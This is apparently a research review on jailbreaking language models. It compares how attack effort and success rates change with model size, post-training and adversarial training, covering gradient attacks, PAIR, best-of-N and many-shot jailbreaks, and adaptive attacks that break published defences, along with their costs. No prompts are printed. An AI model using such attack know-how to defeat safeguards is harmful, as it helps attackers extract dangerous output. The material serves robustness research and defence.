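The early results disagreed. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports almost 39,000 attempts by 324 paid testers to get harmful replies from Anthropic models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from a model of people's preferences, became harder to break as they grew, but only according to automatic harmlessness scores. Those scores came from the same kind of model that had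 supplied the RLHF reward, and the testers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend. There was no trend with size for plain text predictors, models with a prompt asking for harmless answers, or models that returned the least harmful of 16 drafts.

*HarmBench* (2024), which introduced the test set of the same name, compared 33 models under 18 attacks. It found no link between size and robustness within six model families, at sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Robustness differed greatly between families, which suggested that training data and methods mattered far more than size. The paper did not measure how much effort a successful attack took.

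### Rounds to a jailbreak on 40 open models

*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effort needed to jailbreak 40 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. It ran a gradient attack on each model, using 100 harmful requests from the public AdvBench set, and let each search continue until it succeeded. Every model therefore has a success rate of 100%, and the results differ only in the number of rounds. A round is much more work than one GCG attempt because it includes up to ten search steps and at least 30 sampled answers for a judge to score. Unlike TFLOPs, the number of rounds doesn't rise merely because the network is bigger.

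| Series | Billions of parameters | Mean rounds to first success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 1.95, 3.21, 4.21, 8.03, 17.36, 55.61 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 | 2.24, 4.58, 10.13, 7.92, 8.55, 11.28 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8, 2, 4, 9 | 3.62, 7.15, 19.88, 15.59 |
| Llama 3.2 (1, 3) and 3.1 (8) | 1, 3, 8 | 3.13, 3.21, 1.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | 7, 14, 32 | 2.05, 24.12, 6.14 |
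| Mistral | 7, 12, 24 | 4.46, 1.76, 5.71 |
| Granite 4.1 | 3, 8, 30 | 12.92, 13.78, 19.29 |

Qwen2.5 took more rounds to break at every step up in size, with 28 times as many at 32 billion parameters as at 0.5 billion. The number rose about fourfold from 0.5 to 7 billion, close to the estimate for GCG attempts in the previous section, and another sevenfold from 7 to 32 billion. Xiu and colleagues write that only Qwen2.5 rises steadily, but in their figures Granite 4.1 does too, though by only about 50%. In each of the other series, at least one larger model was easier to break than a smaller one.

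The paper describes model size as a significant but incomplete predictor of how many rounds the attack takes in one place, and as a poor predictor in another. Fitting a line to the 40 published means helps explain how both could seem true. On logarithmic scales, size accounts for about a quarter of the variation, and doubling the size goes with about 37% more rounds. But size predicts the number of rounds well only among the 17 Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, where it accounts for about three quarters of the variation. Among the other 23 models it is nearly useless as a predictor, accounting for about 7%.

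### Different training at the same size

Eleven of the models have 7 or 8 billion parameters. The mean number of rounds needed to break them ranges from 1.59 for Llama 3.1 to 55.35 for Google's Gemma 7B, a 35-fold difference. The means differ less across the Qwen2.5 models, even though the largest has 64 times as many parameters as the smallest. Newer models weren't consistently harder to break either. Gemma 7B is older than Llama 3.1, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, from 2023, took 33.91 rounds.

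Some of the models also share a base model. DeepSeek made its 14- and 32-billion-parameter distilled models by training Qwen2.5 base models to imitate the reasoning of its R1 model, while the Qwen team gave the same base models its own post-training. At 32 billion parameters, the median was 27 rounds for Qwen's version and 3 for DeepSeek's, so post-training alone can change the median ninefold. At 14 billion parameters, the median was 14 rounds for Qwen's version and 8 for DeepSeek's, although DeepSeek's had the higher mean because a few requests took very many rounds.

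Xiu and colleagues prefer a different pair, two versions of Xiaomi's MiMo-7B. The base model took 5.33 rounds on average and the RL version 16.90, which they attribute to alignment. According to *MiMo* (2025), the developers' technical report, the RL version started from a model that had already been through SFT on about 500,000 examples, so the comparison covers both stages. The RL reward depended only on mathematics and code, so this isn't a test of safety training either. (The developers also trained a version with RL directly from the base model, which would have isolated the effect of RL.)

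The increase is also less certain than it appears from the means, because it depends heavily on one request. The last column below leaves out each model's hardest request.

| Model | Median | Mean | Maximum | Mean of the other 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 1.59 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 4.46 | 316 | 1.3 |
| MiMo-7B base | 1 | 5.33 | 196 | 3.4 |
| MiMo-7B RL | 2 | 16.90 | 926 | 7.7 |
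| Gemma 7B | 26 | 55.35 | 250 | 53.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 31 | 64.96 | 402 | 61.6 |

A single request took up more than half of the rounds used on MiMo's RL version. With one value that extreme among 100, the standard error of the mean is at least 9 rounds, so a difference of 11.6 could be due to chance. The test also cut every answer off at 256 tokens. If a reasoning model was still writing its chain of thought by then, the judge scored unfinished reasoning, which could make the model look harder to jailbreak than it is. The high round counts for Gemma 7B and GPT-OSS-20B don't depend on one request, though the cut-off could have affected GPT-OSS-20B.

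### How a long tail distorts a fixed budget

Most requests took few rounds to jailbreak, but a few took very many. The median was below 10 rounds for 31 of the 40 models. The hardest request took between 6 and 926 rounds, depending on the model, and more than 30 rounds for 30 of the models. Most studies stop at a fixed budget, so their results depend on where that budget falls in this distribution.

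Xiu and colleagues also ran the attack with a limit of 30 rounds on four models. It succeeded on 100% of requests against Llama 3 8B, 99% against Mistral 7B, and 98% against both Vicuna 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. These rates are nearly equal, even though Qwen2.5 took four times as many rounds as Llama 3 when the search was unlimited. Under the same limit, the attack would have succeeded on at most 50% of requests against GPT-OSS-20B, because the median for that model was 31 rounds. With a limit of one round, it would succeed on at least half the requests against Mistral 7B but fewer than half against Qwen2.5 7B. Success rates under a short limit mostly reflect how a model handles a typical request, while rates under a long limit mostly reflect how it handles its hardest ones. Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests used ten GCG steps, which is about as many search steps as one of these rounds contains.

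PRISM Eval, a company that tests models for harmful behaviour, got similar results with its own automated attack. In its 2025 robustness leaderboard, the attack succeeded on every behaviour tested for 37 of 41 models, but the average number of attempts needed varied more than 300-fold across models.

How much the tail matters depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who would accept any of several harmful answers can abandon a request that keeps failing, so the median better reflects their cost. One who needs a particular answer may have to pay for hundreds of rounds, though that is still not much money. The attack took 3.7 hours for all 100 requests on Llama 3 8B, or a little over a minute a round. At that speed, 926 rounds would take about 18 hours and cost $18 to $36 for a graphics card at $1 to $2 an hour, plus fees for the judge, GPT-4o.

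Some successes that took many rounds may be errors by the judge. A judge that wrongly passes 1% of answers would end the search after 100 rounds on average, even if the model never complied. Xiu and colleagues checked a sample of the judge's scores by hand and agreed with them, but a success after 900 rounds still deserves more suspicion than one after two.

### Success rates across 32 and 59 models

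Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, covered a much wider range of sizes, with 32 open models from 3 to 235 billion parameters. They used five sets of harmful prompts, 56 jailbreak techniques and several attacks that supply misleading reasoning for the model to continue. They measured success rates, not cost. They found no consistent relation between size and safety across all the models, although larger models were more vulnerable in most families, with Gemma an exception. Some of these trends within families are based on only two models, so the evidence that larger models are more vulnerable is weaker than the evidence that there is no overall pattern.

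The results for post-training are clearer than those for size. Distilling DeepSeek-R1's reasoning into Llama 3.1 70B raised one attack's success rate on AdvBench from 7.9% to 58.6% without changing the model's size. Qwen3-Next, with 80 billion parameters, has a reasoning version and a direct version built on the same base model. The reasoning version was the second safest of the 32 models, while the direct version did worse than Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters.

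GPT-OSS-20B was the safest model in this study and the costliest to break in Xiu and colleagues' tests. Llama 3.1 8B's results were far less consistent. Li and colleagues found it safer than three models released a year or more later, yet it took the fewest rounds to break of all 40 models under the gradient attack. Evidently, a ranking by success rate can't replace a ranking by cost when the attacks differ.

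*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) tested 59 models with at most 5 billion parameters against 12 attacks. The rank correlation between model size and average attack success rate was +0.11, indistinguishable from zero. In three pairs of models, one model had only SFT and the other also had DPO. DPO raised the average success rate in all three pairs, from 41.7% to 60.5%, from 53.3% to 62.7%, and from 55.7% to 62.7%. The likely reason, as suggested for Tülu 3, is that the preference data reward helpfulness and include too few refusals.

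The content of the training data made an even larger difference. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had an average success rate of 28.9%. Two other models of the same size, distilled from the same family of teachers but with examples of reasoning about safety, had rates of 6.7% and 1.6%.

None of these studies isolates the effect of size, because model families also differ in their data and release dates. Li and colleagues caution that safety data, methods and effort aren't comparable across families either. They found that a 14-billion-parameter Mistral model from December 2025 was much safer than a 7-billion-parameter one from September 2023, but the reason could be the extra size or two years of further work. Comparing models within a family doesn't fully solve the problem, because their training can differ too. The smaller Qwen3 models, for example, learned from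 the larger ones.

### Lack of skill mistaken for safety

A small model may also resist a jailbreak because it can't follow the prompt. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* tested 12 attacks, including AutoDAN, which evolves long prompts from human-written jailbreaks. Against SmolLM, a model with 135 million parameters, AutoDAN succeeded on 1.4% of requests, while asking directly succeeded on 48.6%. SmolLM was therefore not well defended, despite AutoDAN's low success rate. The small models that seemed most resistant to elaborate attacks also gave the least relevant answers to them, which suggests that they had lost track of the request.

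Among small models, the more capable ones were better at refusing plain requests but fell for elaborate attacks more often. A model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had a correlation of −0.71 with the success rate of plain requests and +0.54 with that of Crescendo, an attack that leads up to the harmful request over several turns. Averaging over all 12 attacks mixes these opposite effects, so the near-zero correlation with size doesn't mean that size had no effect on any of them. In all these comparisons, the attacker's ability stayed fixed while the target's varied.

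How a study scores success can create or hide a trend with model size. *HarmBench* counted any clear attempt at the harmful task as a success, even if the resulting code didn't work, to separate a model's safety from its skill. For copyright requests, it counted a success only if the model reproduced the protected text. Those requests were also the exception to its finding on size. Attacks succeeded more often on the largest models, probably because smaller ones couldn't recall the text.

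Xiu and colleagues' judge scored answers on usefulness and coherence as well as harmfulness, so a weak model could need extra rounds even if it never refused. That may be why one request took 196 rounds on MiMo's base model, which had no post-training.

### Worse answers from jailbroken models

Even a capable model may give a worse answer once jailbroken. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss with harmless questions that have known answers, since checking a real answer about weapons takes expertise and may be dangerous. They used instructions or fine-tuning to make models refuse questions about mathematics or biology, then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and marked the answers. They defined

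jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

and counted only the questions that the jailbroken model answered, so that refusals wouldn't affect the figure.

The jailbreak tax, the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken, reached 92%. Llama 3.1 70B normally got 93.9% of grade-school mathematics problems right, but it lost 91% of that accuracy under the PAIR jailbreak, leaving about 8% of its answers correct. If each answer had that chance of being right, an attacker would need about 12 successful jailbreaks to get one correct answer, and would have to recognise it among the wrong ones. The cost per successful jailbreak would therefore understate the cost per correct answer by a factor of about 12.

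Attackers can avoid much of the accuracy loss by choosing another method. Filling the prompt with example dialogues reduced accuracy only slightly, although it succeeded on fewer than 20% of the biology questions. Across attacks, the accuracy loss had no clear relation to the success rate. Accuracy also fell when the refusals were not artificial. Without extra training, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most mathematics problems that the researchers had reworded to mention bombs or drugs. PAIR got answers to more than 99% of these problems, and accuracy fell by up to 26% across the jailbreaks tested.

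Nikolić and colleagues repeated the tests on Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found a similarly high jailbreak tax, or loss of accuracy, for most attacks at all three sizes. On the biology questions, the attacks that succeeded most often against the largest model also reduced its accuracy the most. If the tax were generally similar across sizes, a larger model would give a jailbreaker better answers only because it was more accurate to begin with.

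Zhu and colleagues found the opposite with Anthropic's models, where the average loss shrank as capability rose. The choice of attacks may explain much of the disagreement. PAIR, which produced the highest tax, rewrites the prompt around the question, and the extra text may distract a model of any size. Zhu and colleagues used only fixed templates and ciphers. For jailbreaks without ciphers, the loss fell sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and stayed in single digits for more capable models. Ciphers reduced accuracy more, and the loss from them shrank more slowly. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might. This lowers the measured loss. The Anthropic models differ in more than size, so these results concern capability in general.

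The studies also disagree about whether jailbreaks reduce performance more on difficult tasks. Nikolić and colleagues found that harder mathematics didn't increase the jailbreak tax. Zhu and colleagues found an average loss of 21.8% on graduate-level science questions that need reasoning, compared with 12.0% on biology questions that mostly need recall. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, which requires a series of steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40% on average under some of the same jailbreaks. An attacker may therefore lose little performance when asking a capable jailbroken model for a fact, but much more when asking it to carry out a long task.

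## Adversarial training at increasing model size

Comparisons between model families can't separate the effect of size from that of training, because developers change both at once. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, varied them separately. They attacked models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, put many of them through adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacks generated against it, and then attacked the trained models again. They also measured the computation used for attack and defence, so their results show how much more computation an attacker needs when the developer doubles the amount used for defence.

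### Six classification tasks and one jailbreak

Most of the models in the study choose between two labels instead of writing answers. Howe and colleagues replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that picks a label, then trained each model on up to 20,000 examples of one task.

| Task | What the model decides |
|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive |
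| Helpful | In which of two conversations the assistant is more helpful |
| Harmless | In which of two conversations the assistant is more harmless |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are the same |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer |

An attack succeeds if it makes the model misclassify an input that it had classified correctly. A seventh task uses harmful requests from StrongREJECT and the ordinary chat versions of Qwen2.5, with GPT-4o as the judge. This task counts only requests that the model refused before the attack.

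Only the seventh task is a jailbreak. Harmless is the closest of the other six, since a similar classifier could filter a chat model's answers, but the smallest and largest models classified only 59% to 71% of its examples correctly even without an attack. Classification suits a study of model size because it needs no judge and because even a model with 7.6 million parameters, too small to hold a conversation, can detect spam. But an attack on a classifier only has to push a score past a threshold, while a jailbreak has to produce a usable answer. Only classifiers were adversarially trained, so the results on attack and defence apply directly to filters but only by analogy to chat models.

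The Pythia family has ten sizes, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, which makes it unusually good for isolating the effect of model size. Qwen2.5 is newer and more capable, but its training data are not public. All three attacks add a string of tokens to the end of the text. RandomToken tries random strings, GCG uses gradients to search for one, and BEAST builds one token by token, keeping the seven best candidates at each step.

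### Larger models without adversarial training

On IMDB film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, its success rate was higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. Size made no visible difference on WordLength. Larger Qwen2.5 classifiers were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam.

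These attacks were very short, with ten GCG steps on three of the tasks and two on the others. In an earlier version of the paper, *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) note that success rates approached 100% when the attack ran for longer.

Chance also has a large effect on robustness. In the blog post *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), the team fine-tuned Pythia models with up to about 1 billion parameters, using several saved versions of each from the last 3% of pretraining. These versions should have been nearly interchangeable, but their robustness varied so much that random factors could outweigh a doubling in size, and sometimes a tenfold increase. Most studies of chat models have only one trained model at each size, so a difference between neighbouring sizes may be due to chance. *Systematic Evaluation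 of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that size didn't predict robustness in seven chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

The exception was StrongREJECT, on which each Qwen2.5 chat model was more robust than the next smaller one. Howe and colleagues suggest this is because the chat models had safety training, and larger models learn more from each training example. Xiu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their attack took 28 times as many rounds on the largest Qwen2.5 chat model as on the smallest, whereas attacks on Qwen2.5 classifiers, which had no safety training, took a similar number of steps at every size. The attacks and tasks differed, though, so the contrast is only suggestive.

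### More computation for the attacker

The trend with attack computation is much cleaner than the trend with size. Success rose smoothly as the attacker spent more, roughly following

log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* × log₁₀(*C*) + *b*

where *p* is the success rate and *C* is the computation spent on each example. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, so ten times the computation multiplies the odds by 10 to the power *a*. If an attack succeeds 10% of the time and *a* is 1, ten times the computation raises its success rate to 53%. If *a* is 0.5, the rate rises only to 26%.

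A larger model could therefore help the defender by lowering *a*, which would make extra computation less useful to the attacker. Howe and colleagues fitted *a* for each model and checked whether it changed with size. This table shows the change in *a* for each tenfold increase in model size, with the share of the variation in *a* that size explains in brackets.

| Task | Pythia, GCG | Pythia, BEAST | Qwen2.5, GCG | Qwen2.5, BEAST |
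|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | −0.08 (9%) | +0.14 (25%) | −0.46 (33%) | +0.25 (32%) |
| Harmless | −0.24 (18%) | −0.09 (6%) | +0.11 (4%) | −0.24 (47%) |
| IMDB | −0.42 (78%) | | | |
| Helpful | −0.33 (80%) | | | |
| PasswordMatch | −0.02 (0%) | | | |
| WordLength | +0.07 (2%) | | | |

Eight of the twelve numbers are negative, which favours larger models, but size explains more than half the variation in only two cases. Each Qwen2.5 figure comes from only four or five models. Howe and colleagues write that larger models "often" have better scaling against attack, and these numbers don't support a much stronger claim.

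### Training against fresh attacks

Each round of adversarial training has three steps:

1. GCG attacks 200 training examples, using the model as it currently stands, and the results go into a pool.
2. The researchers assemble 1,000 examples. Up to 800 come from the pool, with a preference for recent attacks and ones the model still handles badly, and the rest are unaltered.
3. The model trains on these examples, and the researchers save the new version.

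The attack got stronger during training, increasing from 8 steps to 64. Small models went through up to 60 rounds, while the largest went through only five.

On several tasks, adversarial training cut GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, while accuracy on ordinary examples usually held steady or improved. It also reduced the attack's success with far less computation than building a larger model. Howe and colleagues calculated in 2024 that, on IMDB, about thirty times as much pretraining computation cut GCG's success rate from 99% to 15%. Adversarial training cut it from 95% to 2% using less than 2% of the computation spent on pretraining.

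Larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds, and so with fewer examples, but they used more computation. Computation per round rises in proportion to model size, so a model ten times as large would save computation only if it needed less than a tenth as many rounds, and none of the reductions were that large.

Which of these matters more depends on whether examples or computation is scarce. If human testers write the attacks, examples are scarce and the larger model has a big advantage, as Howe and colleagues point out in the blog post. If GCG generates the attacks, computation is scarce, and the search uses nearly all of it. One GCG step takes about 131 passes through the network, so 200 searches of 8 to 64 steps should take roughly 70 to 560 times as much computation as the training that follows (less if the software reuses work between passes).

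The blog post also reported that robustness levelled off lower in small models than in large ones. In the later paper, which used up to 60 rounds of training and an attack that grew stronger, the attack's success rate fell below 5% for models of every size. Small models therefore seem able to become robust, but more slowly than large ones.

### When both sides double their spending

To compare attack with defence, Howe and colleagues hold the model, the task, the attack and the success rate fixed, and vary only the amount of adversarial training. The calculation goes like this:

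1. For each saved version of a model, add up the computation spent on its adversarial training so far, including the searches.
2. Run GCG against that version and find how many steps it takes to flip 2% of the test examples, interpolating between steps where necessary.
3. Convert the steps into computation per example.
4. Divide both amounts by the computation used to pretrain the model, and plot one against the other on logarithmic scales.

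If the slope of the resulting line is *s*, doubling the spending on defence multiplies the spending an attacker needs by 2 to the power *s*. The attacker must spend twice as much at a slope of 1, but only 41% more at a slope of 0.5. Howe and colleagues found slopes below 1 at every model size they studied, so doubling the defence spending less than doubles what the attacker needs. They don't give values for the slopes, so their result doesn't show how much less.

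This reading is more pessimistic than the team's earlier one. The 2024 version used a target of 5% and found rough parity for smaller models on Spam. In a talk that October, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024) still described the relationship as proportional, so a developer could double the attacker's cost by doubling adversarial training.

Dividing attack computation by pretraining computation makes it easier to compare models of different sizes. Every Pythia model saw the same amount of text, so a GCG step takes up the same fraction of pretraining at every size, and the vertical axis is effectively the number of steps. This works less well for Qwen2.5. Howe and colleagues estimate that the smallest model saw 18 trillion tokens and the others 10.5 trillion, so an identical attack takes up 1.7 times as large a fraction of pretraining on the larger models.

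The slopes are uncertain. The test sets had 500 examples, so the 2% threshold is only ten examples. If the search never reaches 2%, the method records no value, which could leave the most robust versions off the chart and make the line look flatter than it should.

According to Gleave, defence took orders of magnitude more computation than attack in absolute terms, but much of this gap comes from how the two are counted. Five rounds of training involve 1,000 GCG searches and sixty rounds involve 12,000, while the attacker's figure is for a single search. The developer trains the model once to protect every input, while attackers need a new search for each one. Whether adversarial training is worthwhile despite the gap depends on how many attacks the developer expects and how much money each one costs. Howe and colleagues observe that making an attack a hundred times more expensive means something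 very different if it starts at one cent than if it starts at $10,000.

### The very long run

A slope below 1 describes one model at a time, but Howe and colleagues also compared the lines for different model sizes. The lines shifted in the defender's favour as models grew. When developers used the same fraction of pretraining compute for defence, attackers had to use a larger fraction against a larger model. Howe and colleagues conjecture that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more compute than defending it.

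"Eventually" could mean a very long time. Suppose defence takes a thousand times as much compute as one attack, and each tenfold increase in model size doubles the attacker's fraction while the defender's stays the same. Closing the gap would take about ten doublings, which means a model ten billion times as large. These rates are invented because the paper gives none, but closing a gap of several orders of magnitude requires either a strong trend or an enormous model.

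The conjecture also depends on measuring compute relative to pretraining. Developers usually train larger models on more text as well, so pretraining compute grows faster than the compute for a GCG step. An attack with the same number of steps would then use less compute as a fraction of pretraining, and the trend would have to overcome that too. There is also a ceiling, because once breaking a model takes as much compute as training an equivalent one without safeguards, an attacker might as well train that model instead.

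Computer vision researchers have been applying computation to this problem for longer. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* reports that the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, rose from 44% to 71% in six years, but it still calls the state of the art far from satisfactory. The best models were often very large ones that industrial laboratories had trained adversarially at great expense.

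### Attacks left out of the training

The training used GCG strings at the end of the text. Howe and colleagues then changed the attack in several ways.

| Attack used in the test | Did the protection carry over? |
|---|---|
| GCG at the end, with 128 steps instead of 64 | Yes, at all sizes |
| BEAST at the end | Yes, at all sizes |
| GCG, nine tenths of the way through the text | Mostly for larger models; some small ones stopped improving |
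| GCG at the beginning | Not reliably at any size |

The last two rows matter most. Moving the string a little way from the end weakened the protection in some small models, while larger ones held up better. This is the study's best evidence that size helps with something training alone doesn't provide. But moving the same kind of string to the beginning defeated the protection at every size, so even the larger models had learned something closer to resisting strings at the end of the text than a general resistance to manipulation. The team ran this test with only one random seed because it is slow. The slopes were also worse for the defender whenever the attack differed from the one in training.

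Training on a weak attack helped little against a strong one. GCG's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75% after they were trained on random strings, and larger models improved less. The 2024 blog post reported that only the larger models benefited, but it tested them with 10 GCG steps, while the later results are for 128. Which model sizes benefit more may therefore depend on how many steps the attacker runs.

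All of these changes are small compared with the difference between a string of tokens and a persuasive story. SafeRL trained on natural-language jailbreaks and then proved weak against gradient attacks, which suggests that protection doesn't transfer easily from natural language to token strings either.

### Attackers who adapt

Howe and colleagues chose their test attacks in advance, but a real attacker can study a defence and design an attack around it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did this to twelve published defences. They used gradient searches, a genetic search in which a language model suggested changes, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. For most defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. The researchers checked the successes by hand, so lenient automated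 grading can't explain them.

Three of the twelve defences relied on training the model. The reinforcement-learning attack broke Circuit Breakers, which defends against jailbreaks, on 100% of HarmBench requests. The other two defend against instructions planted in text that the model reads. MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks, and the adaptive search raised this to 96%. The attack worked against StruQ in every case tested. The remaining nine defences added instructions to the prompt, filtered inputs and outputs, or used a check kept secret from the attacker. The automated attacks did slightly worse against a few of these, succeeding 71% of the time against one filter and 76% against one of the secret checks. The success rate against that check rose to 95% once the attacker learned how it worked.

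Nasr and colleagues attribute the failure of the training-based defences to the use of attacks prepared in advance. Citing the history of computer vision, they argue that adversarial training produces real robustness only if it searches for new attacks against the model as it changes, and then only against the kinds of attack it searches for. The method that Howe and colleagues used does search for new attacks, since it runs GCG against the current model in every round, so the twelve broken defences don't show that it would fail in the same way. But it fell short against a kind of attack it hadn't searched for, in which the string comes at the beginning of the text.

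These results are weaker evidence about cost than the percentages suggest. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker ample computation because they were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They write that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of graphics cards can break it in 24 hours. That is a sensible standard for a security claim, but a defence that raised the cost of an attack from a few cents to a day on a cluster would fail it and still deter most people. The rise in attack success from 2% to 96% shows that the original tests were far too weak, but not how much more MetaSecAlign costs to break than an undefended model.

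Human effort is even harder to measure. On a selected group of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants, taken together, succeeded 100% of the time. This is a reason for caution about any estimate of attack effort based on GCG alone. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and recommend methods that work directly with text, so a defence that makes GCG require ten times as much compute may hardly affect an attacker who doesn't use it.

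### Cheaper training for chat models

Searching for attacks takes up so much of the compute used in adversarial training that a more efficient search could make a large difference. One approach alters the numbers that represent tokens inside the network instead of searching for actual tokens. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) describes this as a way to make adversarial training practical at large scale, and reports a substantial gain in resistance to jailbreaks without excessive refusals. Zhang, Birrell and Ebrahimi (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, also alter these representations, but give extra weight to the attacks that the model handles worst. They also report much lower attack success rates.

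Howe and colleagues suggest that such methods could change the slopes in the defender's favour. Reducing the compute for every search by a constant factor wouldn't change them. If each search took a hundredth of the compute, the whole line would shift, and the developer would get the same protection for about a hundredth of the compute. But an attacker could still keep up with each later doubling of the developer's compute by less than doubling their own. The slope changes only if the new method keeps finding useful attacks after the model has stopped learning much from GCG's.

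These papers mainly report success rates, which can't show whether jailbreaking takes more effort. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) tests its chat models against six attacks, including GCG, BEAST and PAIR, and tries each jailbreak prompt five times. This is a broader set of attacks than Howe and colleagues used, but because the number of tries is fixed, the results don't show how the effort needed for a jailbreak changes with more training.

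*TRACE* (2026), a study of attacks over several turns of conversation, defines the cost of a successful jailbreak as the attacker's average spending per request divided by the success rate. It then divides the cost for a defended model by the cost for the same model undefended. If training cuts the success rate from 50% to 10% while the attacker spends the same on each request, a jailbreak costs five times as much. Reporting this ratio for adversarially trained chat models of several sizes, with an attacker free to change methods, would extend the comparison from classifiers to jailbreaks.

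## Repeated attempts and long prompts full of examples

Unlike gradient and refinement attacks, two simpler attacks don't use each failure to choose the next prompt. Best-of-N jailbreaking sends many random variations of one request until the model complies. Many-shot jailbreaking sends one long prompt that contains many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, followed by the attacker's actual request. The attacker's effort can be measured by the number of attempts in best-of-N and the number of examples in many-shot. Both are easy to count, so researchers have fitted formulas that relate them to attack success. The effect of safety training on the effort required depends on which part of the formula it changes.

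### Why average failure falls slowly

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1%, this is 37% for 100 attempts and 0.004% for 1,000.

Measured over a whole set of requests, failure falls much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why. They confirmed that each request, taken alone, follows the exponential formula. But *p* varies between requests, and after *n* attempts the requests still unbroken are mostly those with *p* below about 1/*n*. The average therefore depends on how many requests have a *p* that small. If the density of requests near zero is *c* × *p*^(*b*−1), then

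average failure = ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ *c* *p*^(*b*−1) d*p* ≈ *c* Γ(*b*) *n*^(−*b*)

where Γ(*b*) is a constant for a given *b*. This is a power law: ten times as many attempts always divides the failure rate by the same number, 10^*b*. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the average implies this pile-up of requests near zero.

If *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then *b* is 1 and the average failure rate after *n* attempts is 1/(*n* + 1), or 1% after 99 attempts. If *p* were instead one half for every request, the one-try success rate would also be 50%, but the failure rate after 99 attempts would be about 10⁻³⁰.

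The power law therefore describes a collection of requests. An attacker who wants an answer to one particular request needs 1/*p* attempts on average, regardless of the other requests in the test set. The exponent depends on which requests the researchers chose. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that power laws are so common partly because benchmark designers aim for a range of difficulty.

### Best-of-N on commercial models

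In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent up to 10,000 variations of each of 159 HarmBench requests to several models and checked the successes by hand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once with the unmodified request. With variations, it complied with 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. Running 100 attempts per request on GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on half the requests. The $9 must be the total for all 159 requests, or about six cents each.

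Hughes and colleagues fitted the formula

−log(success rate) = *a* × *n*^(−*b*)

in which *a* sets the starting level and *b* the rate of decline. When success is close to 100%, the left side nearly equals the failure rate, so this matches the law above. Schaeffer and colleagues published the fitted values. The last three columns below follow from them by arithmetic.

| Model | *a* | *b* | Attempts for 50% success | Attempts for 90% success | Increase in attempts if *a* doubles |
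|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.63 | 0.448 | 20 | 1,300 | 4.7 times |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.64 | 0.492 | 29 | 1,300 | 4.1 times |
| GPT-4o | 3.64 | 0.395 | 67 | 7,800 | 5.8 times |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.44 | 0.312 | 170 | 71,000 | 9.2 times |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6.16 | 0.303 | 1,350 | 680,000 | 9.9 times |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.30 | 0.256 | 5,500 | 8.7 million | 15 times |

Figures above 10,000 are extrapolations. Llama 3 8B has no row because its failure rate fell faster than any power law. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the attack succeeded on every request within the budget, so there was no cluster of requests with success rates near zero.

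The last column follows from solving the formula for *n*. To bring −log(success rate) down to a target *t*, an attacker needs

*n* = (*a* / *t*)^(1/*b*)

attempts. Doubling *a* multiplies that by 2^(1/*b*), which is about 10 when *b* is 0.3. Halving *b* squares it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, doubling *a* would raise the attempts needed for 50% success from 170 to about 1,600, and halving *b* would raise them to about 29,000. Changing the level can therefore make an attack much more expensive, but the price stays finite, and at these prices it may stay trivial. Doubling *a* for GPT-4o would still leave the cost per request well under a dollar.

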